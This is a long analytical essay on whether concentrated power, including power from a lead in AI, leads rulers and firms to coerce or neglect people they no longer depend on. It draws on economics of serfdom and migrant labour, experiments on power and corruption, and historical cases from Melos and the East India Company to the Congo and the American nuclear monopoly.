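Rulers and landowners who badly need workers can raise wages or stop workers from leaving. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), Evsey Domar argued that they are tempted to use force when land is free for the taking, because free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can never all exist together. If anyone can take up empty land, no peasant will work for a landlord for less than he could earn on his own farm. The landlord then gets nothing from owning land unless the law ties the peasant to it. Russia gained vast, thinly populated lands in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and its law code of 1649 bound peasants to their lords permanently.

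Domar recognised that western Europe didn't fit. The Black Death of 1347 to 1351 killed between a third and a half of the population, which made labour very scarce. English landowners tried to control their workers through the Statute of Labourers of 1351, which capped wages at their level before the plague and punished workers who left their employers early. The law failed in the long run. Real wages roughly doubled over the next century, and serfdom had almost disappeared from England by 1500. In much of eastern Europe, however, landlords tightened their hold over the peasants in the following centuries.

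In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky built a model that allows for both outcomes. A worker could get u by going elsewhere, but a landlord can spend money on guards who reduce that by f, so the landlord only has to offer the worker something worth u − f. He pays a wage after a good harvest and punishes the worker after a bad one, so each unit of f saves him one unit of wages whenever the harvest is good. If the worker's effort produces a good harvest eight years in ten, each unit of f saves an average of 0.8 units of wages a year, compared with 0.4 if it produces one only four years in ten.

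Scarce labour makes each worker's output more valuable, so the landlord wants more effort and gains more from force. But it also raises u, since other employers are short of workers too, and that makes effort harder to obtain and force less worthwhile. Which effect is stronger depends on whether workers can reach those other employers. English peasants could often flee to a town or to another lord who would ask no questions. Towns in the east were generally fewer and weaker, and landlords there had more control over the courts that dealt with runaways.

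In *Was Domar Right?* (2017), Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie tested Domar's idea statistically, using data from 11,349 Bohemian villages in 1757. All the villages were already under serfdom, so the legal system was much the same in each. Villages with more land per worker faced heavier coercion. This supports Domar's idea where peasants had few means of escape, but it is weak evidence about places where they had more.

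Making it easier for workers to leave their employers has raised their pay in modern times. Many migrant workers in the Gulf have needed their employer's permission to change jobs. In 2011, the United Arab Emirates began letting them change jobs without it once their contracts ended. Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang (2016), in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets*, estimated that this raised the earnings of migrants already in the country by about 10%. Employers had needed these workers just as much before the reform but paid them less.

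The same Gulf states therefore gave public money to citizens whose work the economy could largely do without, while strictly controlling migrants whose work it relied on. A government that needs people's work may coerce them if they can't leave or refuse. One that doesn't need their work lacks that reason to coerce them, but it also has less to lose by neglecting them, so they depend on whatever other leverage they have.

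### What carries over to AI?

AI could reduce a government's need for its people more than oil has. An oil state can do without most of its citizens' taxes, but it still needs soldiers, police and clerks, and it usually hires many of them from its own population. If AI replaced these workers, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the danger would be greater than the evidence from oil states suggests.

The comparison with oil may overstate the risk for countries that never receive the money. Andersen and Ross found no resource curse while foreign companies were taking most of the oil profits, and many countries might be in a similar position with American or Chinese AI companies. The governments of oil-producing countries at least had something to bargain with, because the oil lay under their own territory. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that oil companies came to governments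 to get access to a resource, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing one. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) predicts that countries that host AI laboratories or data centres will capture profits more easily than countries that import AI services.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models what could happen to a country whose AI profits flow abroad. In the model, corporate tax raised almost nothing from those profits in the long run, and a robot tax missed them because it applied only to physical machines. A levy on digital services raised much more. The foreign owner also reinvested its profits and gradually bought up the country's own capital. The size of the profits is assumed, so the model illustrates a mechanism and doesn't forecast amounts. A government in this position would still need its people's taxes, but they would have little income to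 tax if AI had also replaced their jobs, which foreign oil companies never did to a whole workforce.

Institutions that existed before a windfall seem to limit the damage, which is the most encouraging finding for established democracies. Ross noted that large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States, and the Brazilian comparison is consistent with this. Strong institutions may not be necessary, though. Timor-Leste was poor, newly independent and extremely dependent on oil, yet it became a stable democracy, perhaps because its main parties were committed to democracy.

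Pensioners are another hopeful precedent. Rich democracies need few of them as workers or soldiers, yet spend an average of about 8% of GDP on public pensions. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger voters expect to become pensioners. This suggests that voting can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while others still work and pay taxes.

Nobody knows how far that protection would extend if the other people stopped working too, because no established democracy has yet tried to run without its people's taxes and work. Norway still depends on taxpayers despite its oil. The government puts its oil revenue into a fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value each year, so taxes on the rest of the economy cover most of the budget.

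## Does holding power change how people treat others?

The history of oil states and mass armies shows how governments behaved, but it can't show whether power corrupted the people who ran them, revealed what they were already like, or was gained through a selection process that favored people who treat others badly. Psychologists can get further by assigning power at random. If the people who receive it then treat others worse than those who don't, selection can't explain the difference.

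### Giving people power

In an early experiment, *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), David Kipnis had 28 students each manage a few workers in a simulated company. Half could raise or cut pay, transfer workers or fire them, while the others could only use persuasion. The workers didn't exist, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance, so both groups of managers saw the same performance. The managers with more powers still rated the work lower, took credit for it, and were less keen to spend time with the workers. Kipnis thought that people who control someone's pay come to see that person's effort as their own doing, and so think less of the person. That would be a case of power corrupting people, though the sample was very small.

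The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is far more famous but is weaker evidence. Philip Zimbardo paid students to play guards and prisoners, and ended the experiment after six days because some guards had become cruel. The historian Thibault Le Texier reported in 2019, based on the archives, that the experimenters had coached the guards on how to treat the prisoners.

Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson combined the early findings into the approach-inhibition theory in 2003. According to the theory, people with power have more resources and meet less interference, so they attend to rewards, feel better and act on impulse, while people without power watch for threats and hold back. The theory predicts that powerful people will more often see others as a means to their own ends, but also that they will act more boldly in general, including when they help others.

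Power may also make people less likely to take others' perspectives, but a standard illustration of this effect did not replicate reliably. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked people to recall a time when they had power over someone, or someone had power over them, and then to draw a letter E on their own forehead. About 33% of the first group drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of the second group. Charles Ebersole and many collaborators repeated the test for *Many Labs 3* (2016), with about 2,700 students at 20 sites and more than 700 people online, and found no reliable effect. Galinsky's paper included other tests, so this doesn't refute the whole idea, but the forehead result shouldn't be used as evidence for it.

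### Dividing real money

Asking participants to remember having power is a poor substitute for giving them power, and they may guess what the experimenter hopes to see. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) largely avoided these problems by giving randomly chosen leaders real money to divide between themselves and their followers.

In the first of two experiments, 162 Swiss business students acted as leaders. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to raise the follower's pay by 20, or gain 50 points by cutting the follower's pay by 60. Some leaders had three followers. Some had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and cut the followers' pay by 180. Everyone was anonymous, and the followers had no say.

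The predicted chance that a leader would pick a harmful option was 39% with one follower and three options. It was 61% with more followers, 59% with more options, and 78% with both.

Followers couldn't retaliate, so r in the first section's decision rule was about zero. The leader's gain was always five-sixths of the followers' total loss, so at any level of power, a leader should have preferred the harmful options to the default whenever w, the weight on others, was below 0.83. But the share of leaders who did harm doubled with more power, which suggests that power lowered the weight they placed on others.

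There are other explanations. With three followers, each lost only 20 points instead of 60, which a leader may have found easier to accept. The fourth option also offered a larger gain, which could change a leader's choice without any change in values. Suppose a leader gives followers' losses a weight of 0.5 and feels a fixed amount of guilt, worth 30 points, about breaking a norm. Taking the extra 50 is worth 50 − 30 − 30 = −10, so the leader refuses. Taking 150 is worth 150 − 90 − 30 = +30, so the leader accepts.

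In the second experiment, 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. Beforehand, everyone voted on what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the harmful option. Bendahan and colleagues then gave 72 of the leaders two extra followers after five rounds and a very harmful option after ten. Among leaders who had not endorsed the harmful option, 19% of those with extra power avoided it throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 47% of those without. The chance that a leader did harm in every round of a five-round stage rose from 20% to 25% and then 39% in the high-power group, but stayed between 13% and 15% in the other group.

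Even without the extra power, more than half of the leaders took the money at least once, breaking the standard they had just set. They already had full control over a follower who could do nothing about it, so most of them did not have to be corrupted by more power first.

Students who scored higher on a personality test of honesty did less harm at first, but extra power affected them about as much as it affected other students. Power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) suggested that a growing sense of entitlement might link power to corruption, and *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019) reported suggestive evidence that power over others makes people reason less from moral principle. Both are proposed explanations of how power might corrupt people, and neither is settled.

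### Does power reveal character?

Honesty gave no protection in the Swiss experiment, but moral identity did in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues. Moral identity is how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. The paper measured it in a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment.

In the experiment, each student could take up to 10 points from a shared pool, but everyone would lose if they took too much between them. Students who had just written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among students who had written about feeling powerful, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5.

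DeCelles and colleagues think that feeling powerful made the more moral students more alert to the moral side of the choice and the others less so. If so, power changed how people behaved, in a direction that depended on who they were. The result also looks like power revealing character, since the two groups had behaved alike until they felt powerful. But writing an essay didn't free anybody from punishment, so it lifted no restraint, and it made the more moral students *less* selfish than they had been, which removing a restraint wouldn't do.

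Tyler Sabey, who led the largest review of this research, takes a similar view. In the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder*, he compares power to caffeine, saying that it "enhances or ignites what would normally be there". This suggests choosing leaders carefully, but that advice is less reassuring because the honest leaders in the Swiss experiment did not reliably resist the effects of power.

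### What hundreds of studies add up to

Sabey's review, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), combined 1,712 effects from 432 manuscripts with nearly 270,000 participants. It supports the theory of Keltner and his co-authors and suggests that power works more through how people feel than how they think. People with power helped others and spoke up more, but they were also more aggressive and took more risks. We therefore can't tell from a finding that power makes people bolder whether those around them end up better or worse off.

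Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled 261 effects from 154 papers and analyzed good and bad behavior separately. They estimated how strongly each correlates with power, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Relationship | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power and harmful pursuit of one's goals (lying, aggression, abusive management) | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
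| Power and harmless or useful pursuit of one's goals (speaking up, innovating, sharing knowledge) | 0.21 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Power and attention to others (giving, trusting, helping) | −0.07 | −0.15 to 0.00 |

A correlation of 0.19 is modest. If people were split at the median for power and again for harmful behaviour, roughly 60% of the more powerful half would fall in the more harmful half, compared with 40% of the less powerful half. The true correlation also seems to vary a lot between settings. Wei and Jiao estimate that it ranges from about −0.17 to 0.51, so in some settings powerful people seem to behave better than others.

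The measured effect of power on kindness is even smaller. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 effects from 48 papers with 14,871 participants. All of the experiments made people feel powerful or powerless for a short time, then measured whether they gave, helped or cooperated. The average difference was −0.08 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.11, so power made no detectable difference overall. Results also did not differ detectably between experiments that gave people an actual role and those that had them recall one.

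Again, the effects vary widely around the average. People who felt powerful were kinder by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see their behaviour and less kind by 0.37 when nobody could, though the second result falls just short of statistical significance. An appeal to self-interest ("giving will make you feel good") also worked much better on people who felt powerful (0.72), while an appeal to the good of others made no difference (−0.07).

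The figure for visible behaviour may be unreliable. It rests on only ten effects. Four of them, including the three largest, come from a thesis by Yang Chi and an article by Yang and colleagues. The two works list experiments with identical group sizes and proportions of women, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted the same experiments twice. Five of the ten effects also involved an appeal to self-interest, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an audience from that of the appeal. Several other entries in Zhu and colleagues' list have a minus sign even though the interval is entirely positive, such as −0.88 with an interval from 0.62 to 1.14. These may be errors only in the printed table, but if the analysis has them too, correcting them would change the overall average.

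Still, it makes sense that an audience would matter, because a person who gives in public gains a better reputation as well as the satisfaction of having helped. Imada (2022), in *Power, Reputation, and Cooperation*, ran 14 studies and found that making people feel powerful didn't reduce their concern for their reputation. But they cooperated more with those above them in a hierarchy than with equals or subordinates. This is an example of the dependence effect, since the same people behaved differently depending on who could help or harm them.

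### Culture

Much of this research comes from Europe and North America, and power may not mean the same thing everywhere. Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) ran four studies with 447 participants, including samples from Britain and China, and measured behaviour such as taking bribes. Power was associated with more corruption in individualist cultures and less in collectivist cultures, which put more emphasis on duties to the group.

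Zhu and colleagues found no such difference for kindness. The average effect was −0.13 in Eastern samples and 0.02 in Western ones, a gap well within chance. Wei and Jiao found that feeling powerful had a somewhat stronger effect on how boldly people pursued their goals in countries that accept large inequalities of power. These studies measured different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they give little reason to predict that an American or a Chinese leader would cope better with great power. Guinote (2016) reviewed several rival theories, including her own theory that power makes people follow whatever goal the situation makes most prominent. That could explain why the results vary so much, but a theory that fits both good and bad behaviour is hard to test unless researchers state the goal in advance.

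### Who ends up with power?

Random assignment deliberately leaves out selection. Outside the laboratory, people seek power, and others choose whom to give it to.

Emily Grijalva and colleagues pooled studies in *Narcissism and Leadership* (2015) and found a correlation of about 0.16 between narcissism and emerging as a leader. Most of this correlation seems to arise because narcissists are outgoing. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), Karen Landay and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.07 for psychopathic traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse.

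Small correlations could matter more at the very top. If the 0.16 correlation for narcissism held at every level, and one person in 10,000 reached the highest positions, those people would be about 0.6 standard deviations more narcissistic than average. For psychopathic traits, the figure would be about 0.3. This assumes that the same qualities help people advance at each step, which may not be true. A student group choosing a leader after an hour's discussion knows less about the candidates than a board that has watched someone work for ten years.

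In a 2020 paper, Cameron Anderson and colleagues compared students' personalities with how much power they had at work about 14 years later. Selfish, combative and manipulative people had risen no higher than anyone else. They gained some power by intimidating others but lost about as much by being less generous and having worse relationships. This is only partly comforting, since such people still reached powerful positions about as often as everyone else.

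Selection also depends on what the job offers. In India, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang had students roll dice in private and paid them according to the numbers they reported. Students who reported suspiciously high numbers were more likely to want a government job. When Sebastian Barfort and colleagues ran a similar test in Denmark, where corruption is very low, the more honest students were more likely to want one. Positions that allow people to enrich themselves seem to attract those who would do it. If that holds for AI, the kind of person who wants to run a leading AI company could change as the position becomes more powerful, even if the people already working there don't change.

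### From a few minutes of power to years of it

Most of these experiments give people power for less than an hour. Leaders in real office have years to get used to privileges, lose touch with critics and gather flattering advisers. But they also have duties, colleagues and scrutiny that the experiments leave out. The experiments could therefore understate or overstate the harm.

In their review, Wei and Jiao found that holding a high position and feeling powerful correlated at only 0.42, so many people in senior jobs don't feel especially powerful. The bold pursuit of goals, both good and bad, correlated at 0.23 with feeling powerful but at only 0.09 with holding a high position. Experiments that produce a strong feeling of power may therefore exaggerate what a promotion does to most people. A founder who controls a company outright, or a ruler without rivals, may resemble the participants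 in those experiments more than an ordinary manager does.

Luck largely decides who wins a close election, so comparing narrow winners with narrow losers is something like an experiment on the effects of holding office. Enemark et al. (2016) had Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost play games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to return a favour. Holding office made politicians more reciprocal. This is good evidence that office itself changes people's behaviour, but it is hard to say whether the change is for better or worse, because a reciprocal politician may reward voters who supported her or a company that bribed her.

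Whether winning office makes politicians richer depends on the setting. Berg (2020), in *On the Returns to Holding Political Office*, compared Swedish local candidates who narrowly won a seat with candidates from the same party who narrowly missed one, and found that the winners earned no more in the short or long run. In India, Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig (2014) found that winning candidates' wealth grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster than that of runners-up. The gains went mainly to those who became ministers. Ministers have more power than ordinary members but also more opportunities to profit from office, so their larger gains don't show that they cared less about the public.

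Time in office seems to matter as well. Decio Coviello and Stefano Gagliarducci (2017) compared Italian towns where the mayor had narrowly won or lost another term. Towns that kept their mayor got worse deals on public contracts, probably because officials and local firms had had time to start colluding. A laboratory session would miss this effect, which can arise from changes in relationships and opportunities without any change in the mayor's character.

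The clearest field evidence concerns voters' leverage over politicians. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so voters can punish a first-term mayor at the next election but not a second-term one. In 2011, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used government audits to compare the two groups and found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less money. They also checked whether second-term mayors were a different sort of politician or more experienced at stealing, and concluded that the prospect of re-election explained most of the gap.

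### From one person to an organisation

Decisions in a company or a state pass through executives, directors, staff and investors, any of whom might object, so the organisation has no single weight on others. Under the decision rule, an employee who threatens to resign or go to the press raises r, even if the chief executive's own w has fallen to zero. An experiment on a leader who decides alone leaves these people out, so its results apply best to organisations where one person can overrule everyone else, or where few people remain who could refuse.

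Groups don't always make kinder decisions than individuals. When Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui had pairs of people divide money with another pair in 1997, the more generous member tended to prevail. But when Wolfgang Luhan, Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter ran a similar experiment with teams of three in 2009, the teams were more selfish than individuals.

Organisations also let people do harm indirectly. John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber (2010) let some participants hire an agent to divide money for them. The agents competed to be hired, and recipients ended up with much less than when participants divided the money themselves. The participants who hired agents never had to take the money, only to keep choosing agents who did. Investors are in much the same position when they replace a cautious chief executive with one who promises higher returns, and the company's conduct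 can then worsen even though no individual in it has changed.

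## How have states and empires treated people they could overpower?

Some states have held power over whole peoples for decades. Causes are harder to separate in these cases than in the experiments, but the harms were far larger.

### The Athenians at Melos

In 416 BC Athens, the strongest naval power in Greece, sent a fleet against the small island of Melos, which had refused to join its empire. Thucydides, in *The History of the Peloponnesian War*, presents the talks as a dialogue. The Athenian envoys refuse to discuss justice, which they say applies only between equals, "while the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must." They add that anyone with the same power would act as they do. The Melians would not submit, and they lost the siege that followed. According to Thucydides, the Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves,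 and sent 500 colonists to settle the island.

In Thucydides' account, the Athenian envoys to Melos explain that Athens rules over resentful subjects, who would take an independent island as proof that Athens was too weak to conquer it. Friendship with Melos would therefore hurt Athens more than Melian hostility would. The envoys also offered terms, under which the Melians would pay tribute and keep their land. The dialogue describes an insecure empire making an example of Melos rather than treating it with indifference, though people often quote the line about the strong as if Athens had nothing to fear. Thucydides was in exile when the talks took place and probably composed much of the dialogue himself, so it is better evidence of how a contemporary understood empire than of what the envoys said.

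The Melians warned that if Athens ever fell, others would take revenge. Athens surrendered to Sparta 12 years later, and Xenophon reports that Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy it. Sparta refused, citing what Athens had done for Greece in the wars against Persia. It may also have wanted Athens as a counterweight to Thebes. Sparta could have treated Athens as Athens had treated Melos, but whatever its motives, it chose not to. The Athenian envoys were therefore wrong that everybody in their position would act as they did.

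### Waltz on unbalanced power

Kenneth Waltz was the leading theorist of the school that explains what states do by how power is distributed among them. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he made the more modest claim that unbalanced power is a potential danger to others whoever holds it. He included states with good intentions, because a powerful state defines peace and justice to its own liking.

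Waltz expected such a state to be more erratic than cruel. During the Cold War, other countries could count on American protection because protecting them served American security. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States could act abroad when it felt like it. By his account, it did nothing about the genocidal war in Bosnia until Senator Robert Dole made the war an issue in a presidential election. In terms of the decision rule, the United States had lost a selfish reason to help, and it put too little weight on the Bosnians to help without one.

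Waltz cited a century of American interventions in Central America and the Caribbean as examples of harm that a dominant state does directly. He gets the details of one wrong, writing that the United States toppled Juan Bosch, the elected president of the Dominican Republic, by sending 23,000 troops. Dominican officers had overthrown Bosch in 1963, and the American troops arrived in 1965, during an uprising to bring him back. The case still supports his point, since the United States used force to settle who would govern a weak neighbour.

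Waltz also predicted that other states would build up their strength or form alliances to restore the balance. China has done so, but most of the rich democracies have stayed allied with the United States, which suggests that they feared it less than his theory implies, or feared another state more.

### Does power kill?

The political scientist R. J. Rummel used the word *democide* for any intentional killing of unarmed people by a government, including deliberate famine and the bombing of cities. His *20th Century Democide* estimates that governments killed nearly 170 million people in this way between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the number who died in battle. He attributed about 1% of these deaths to democracies and adapted Acton's dictum to say that "power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely."

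Rummel's figures are unreliable. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Dulić (2004) checked those for communist Yugoslavia and found that many came from hearsay or highly biased authors, and that Rummel's middle estimate was much too high when compared with population research. Rummel assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out, but they may not, because an estimate can be too high by any amount but can't fall below zero. If three writers put a death toll at 10,000, 20,000 and 300,000, the average is 110,000, so one careless writer can greatly inflate the result. Rummel defended his work, but in *A Reply to Rummel*, Dulić (2004) objected that Rummel had avoided the main criticism, which concerned his sources.

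Rummel's ranking of regimes is more reliable than his totals, because even his lowest figure for authoritarian governments exceeds his highest for democracies. But the ranking depends on whose deaths are counted. Rummel originally counted 870,000 deaths in colonies. He later added 50 million, which, together with a higher figure for China, brought his total to 262 million. Several colonial powers had elected governments at home. If those countries were responsible for even half of the added colonial deaths, the democratic share of the total would rise from 1% to about 10%.

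Rummel acknowledged that democracies had killed many foreigners, for instance in the Philippines, in British concentration camps in South Africa and in the bombing of German and Japanese cities. He thought this fitted his theory because governments had hidden these killings from their voters, but some were public knowledge. British newspapers celebrated the thousand-bomber raid on Cologne in 1942, and President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima himself. A simpler explanation is that foreigners can't vote. Rummel mostly used "power" to mean a lack of checks on a government, and elections are a check that only its citizens can use.

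In *The Comparative Analysis of Mass Atrocities and Genocide* (2017), Barbara Harff, who has compared genocides since the 1980s, assessed Rummel's work and called a regime's power "a permissive condition, not a root cause" of mass violence. Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states, yet its executions number in the hundreds. Sri Lanka was a democracy when its death squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people in 1989 and 1990, during a rebellion that threatened to overthrow the government. In Harff's own statistical model, the collapse of an autocratic state was three and a half times as likely to lead to mass killing as the collapse of a democratic one, given the other risk factors, which included an ideology that excludes certain groups and rule by an ethnic minority.

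*Why Genocide Occurs* (2016) reached a similar result by comparing 139 cases, some with genocide and some without. Autocracy led to genocide when the ethnicity of the elite mattered politically and there was also either an exclusionary ideology or political upheaval. These models explain past cases better than they predict new ones. *New Lessons Learned?* (Hazlett 2011) tested Harff's model on a further decade of data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustment.

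Democratic restraints on a government seem to reduce torture, political imprisonment and smaller-scale killings only when those restraints are strong. Davenport and Armstrong (2004), in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, compared countries between 1976 and 1996. They found that a higher democracy score made no difference to repression until a country reached about 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, above which repression fell sharply. Political Violence at Glance's *Does Democracy Constrain Rulers or Pacify Dissidents?* applies this to Morocco, where the limited reforms of 2011 didn't lessen repression. Part of the relationship may come from how researchers measure democracy, though. *When do democracies repress less* (2021) cites James Vreeland's objection that some widely used democracy scores already take political violence into account, so a violent country gets a low score partly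 because it is violent.

Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights* reports that democratic institutions stop limiting torture once a government faces violent opposition, partly because frightened citizens no longer hold it to account. Møller and Skaaning cite Christian Davenport's finding that single-party states have generally been less repressive than other autocracies. These findings suggest that fear and the type of autocracy, as well as power, affect how many people a government hurts.

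### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company was a private British trading company that conquered Bengal, one of the richest regions of India. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whom it had defeated, granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Drought then ruined the harvests, and the company kept collecting taxes through the famine of 1769 and 1770. W. W. Hunter, a British official who studied its records a century later, found that it had waived less than 5% of the land tax and raised it by 10% for the next year. The company paid its shareholders a 12.5% dividend in 1771.

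Nobody knows how many people died. In a 2026 Bloomberg opinion column comparing the company with today's AI developers, Gautam Mukunda gives a range of one million to ten million. The higher figure goes back to Warren Hastings, who became the company's governor in 1772 and guessed that a third of the population had died. The historian Rajat Datta argues for a figure closer to 1.2 million.

The company needed these people because their taxes paid for the cloth it exported, which it had previously bought with silver from Britain. On the simplest version of the dependence effect, it should have kept them alive. But its officials there didn't share its long-term interest. Suppose that collecting an extra 10 this year would reduce revenue by 2 in each of the next 20 years, because farmers die or flee. The company would lose 40 to gain 10. An official who planned to go home in three years would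 count only 6 of that loss, so he would collect the extra 10.

The people of Bengal had almost no way to object. Their former ruler, the nawab, lived on an allowance from the East India Company, which ran its own courts and, at its height, had an army of about 260,000. Parliament could object, but Mukunda notes that in the 1770s nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned company shares or took its money.

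The East India Company had always depended on London, and Parliament started to use that leverage when the company ran short of cash. In 1772 the company had to ask the government for a loan, and in return it had to accept the Regulating Act of 1773, which gave ministers some say over its rule in India. A second law in 1784 put its political decisions under a government board. Parliament also impeached Warren Hastings, the company's former governor-general, for misrule, though the House of Lords acquitted him in 1795. Britain took over the company's territory and army after the Indian rebellion of 1857.

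Famines continued in India after power passed from the East India Company's shareholders to a government that answered to the British Parliament. More than five million people died in the famine of 1876 to 1878, and two to three million in Bengal in 1943. The change had given leverage to the British public, who weren't the ones going hungry. Independent India has had food crises but nothing on that scale. The economist Amartya Sen credits elections and a free press, which make it dangerous for a government to let its voters starve.

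### Leopold II's Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium persuaded the European powers and the United States to recognise the Congo as his personal possession in 1884 and 1885. He never went there. When demand for bicycle and car tyres created a rubber boom, his officials forced villagers to gather rubber from wild vines. Soldiers took women hostage until the men had met their quotas, and cut off hands to prove they hadn't wasted bullets. Estimates of the population lost to violence, hunger and disease run from over one million to more than ten million. Historians can't narrow this range much because no census existed.

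Leopold used so much force because he depended completely on Congolese labour. The villagers had no other employer and little hope of escape, conditions under which research on serfdom predicts coercion. Refusing to work was also more dangerous for them than for a striking worker, since the soldiers gained nothing by keeping any particular village alive once its rubber vines had run out.

Leopold II, who plundered the Congo, was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, where he signed laws restricting child labour and the vote spread to all adult men. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who helped develop selectorate theory, used this contrast in *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (2007). In Belgium, Leopold's government needed a broad coalition, while in the Congo he needed only to pay his officers and soldiers. This comes close to a controlled comparison because the ruler's character was the same in both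 places, but Leopold may have cared much less about Africans than about Belgians. Bueno de Mesquita responds that Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese himself, later plundered the country too when he depended on a similarly small group. Mobutu's rule was corrupt and brutal but killed far fewer people, so racism probably explains some of the difference between Leopold's conduct in Belgium and in the Congo.

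The abuses ended because outsiders could see them and could put some pressure on Leopold. E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk, noticed that ships brought rubber and ivory to Antwerp and went back carrying mostly guns and ammunition, and he concluded that nobody was paying for the goods. Missionaries supplied photographs, and the British consul Roger Casement confirmed the abuses in a 1904 report. Leopold's claim to the Congo depended on recognition by other governments, and British and American pressure helped push the Belgian parliament to annex it in 1908. The parliament awarded him 50 million francs in gratitude. By then wild rubber was also running out and plantations in Asia were about to undercut it, so there was less to gain from resisting the campaign.

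### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Within weeks it dropped two, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people, most of them civilians. It used none after Japan surrendered, though some people wanted it to go further. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the bomb, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would not let any country outside its firm alliances have atomic weapons. President Truman never attacked the Soviet Union to stop it from getting them, and in 1950 he publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

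The American monopoly on the bomb fell well short of decisive capability. The United States had only about 13 bombs in 1947 and around 50 in 1948. The Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack, while American forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million. American intelligence also thought the Soviet Union would probably not have a bomb until 1953, so waiting seemed less risky than it was. Even a president who cared nothing for Soviet lives might have chosen not to attack.

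In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. It offered to give up its own bombs, but only after inspections were in place, along with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its research first, while the Americans kept their weapons and their knowledge of how to build more. Soviet negotiators wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. Under the plan, the United States would have given up a monopoly that few expected to last, in exchange for making sure that no rival caught up.

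Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, a little over 1% of US national income a year. It wanted customers for its exports, and it feared that hungry voters would choose communist governments, but this was an unusually kind way to pursue those aims. The Soviet Union, which had similar worries about its neighbours, took factories and reparations from several of them.

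Threats might also have gained the Americans less than one would expect. In 1948 Stalin blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin even though only the United States had the bomb, and the Americans flew in food and coal. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, examined more than 200 attempts to force a concession by military threat and found that states with nuclear weapons succeeded no more often than states without them. They argue that a bomb is of little use for seizing territory, and that using one over a limited dispute would do its owner too much harm for the threat to be believable. In the same journal that year, Matthew Kroenig looked only at crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with more nuclear weapons usually did better. However, his sample covers just 20 crises, and the side with more warheads often had other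 advantages too.

If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, America's restraint in the late 1940s is weaker evidence about its values than it seems. A weapon that mostly destroys things gives its owner few chances to exploit people. AI systems that could gather intelligence, run a police force or replace a foreign country's industries would offer many more.

### Why a victor might hold back

John Ikenberry explained American conduct after 1945 without assuming much kindness. His *After Victory* (2001) compares what the winners did after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A winner can dominate the others, leave them to themselves, or bind itself by rules and institutions that they help to run, which Ikenberry called strategic restraint. This restraint reassures weaker states that the winner will neither exploit nor abandon them, so they cooperate more readily. The rules may also outlast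 the winner's advantage.

Suppose a dominant state can take 100 a year from weaker states but must spend 40 of it holding them down, for a net gain of 60. Shared rules would bring it 45 a year for 30 years, or 1,350 in total. Coercion would bring 600 if its dominance lasted ten years and 1,800 if it lasted all 30. A state that cared only about its own gain would therefore choose shared rules if it expected to dominate for less than 22.5 years.

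Two of the numbers could change for an actor with a large lead in AI. If it believed its lead was permanent, it would see no need to insure against later weakness. If machines did the policing, the 40 might fall to 10, and coercion would become worthwhile after only 15 years. Ikenberry's theory gives a good reason to expect restraint from a leader that expects to decline, but much less reason if the leader thinks its lead is permanent.

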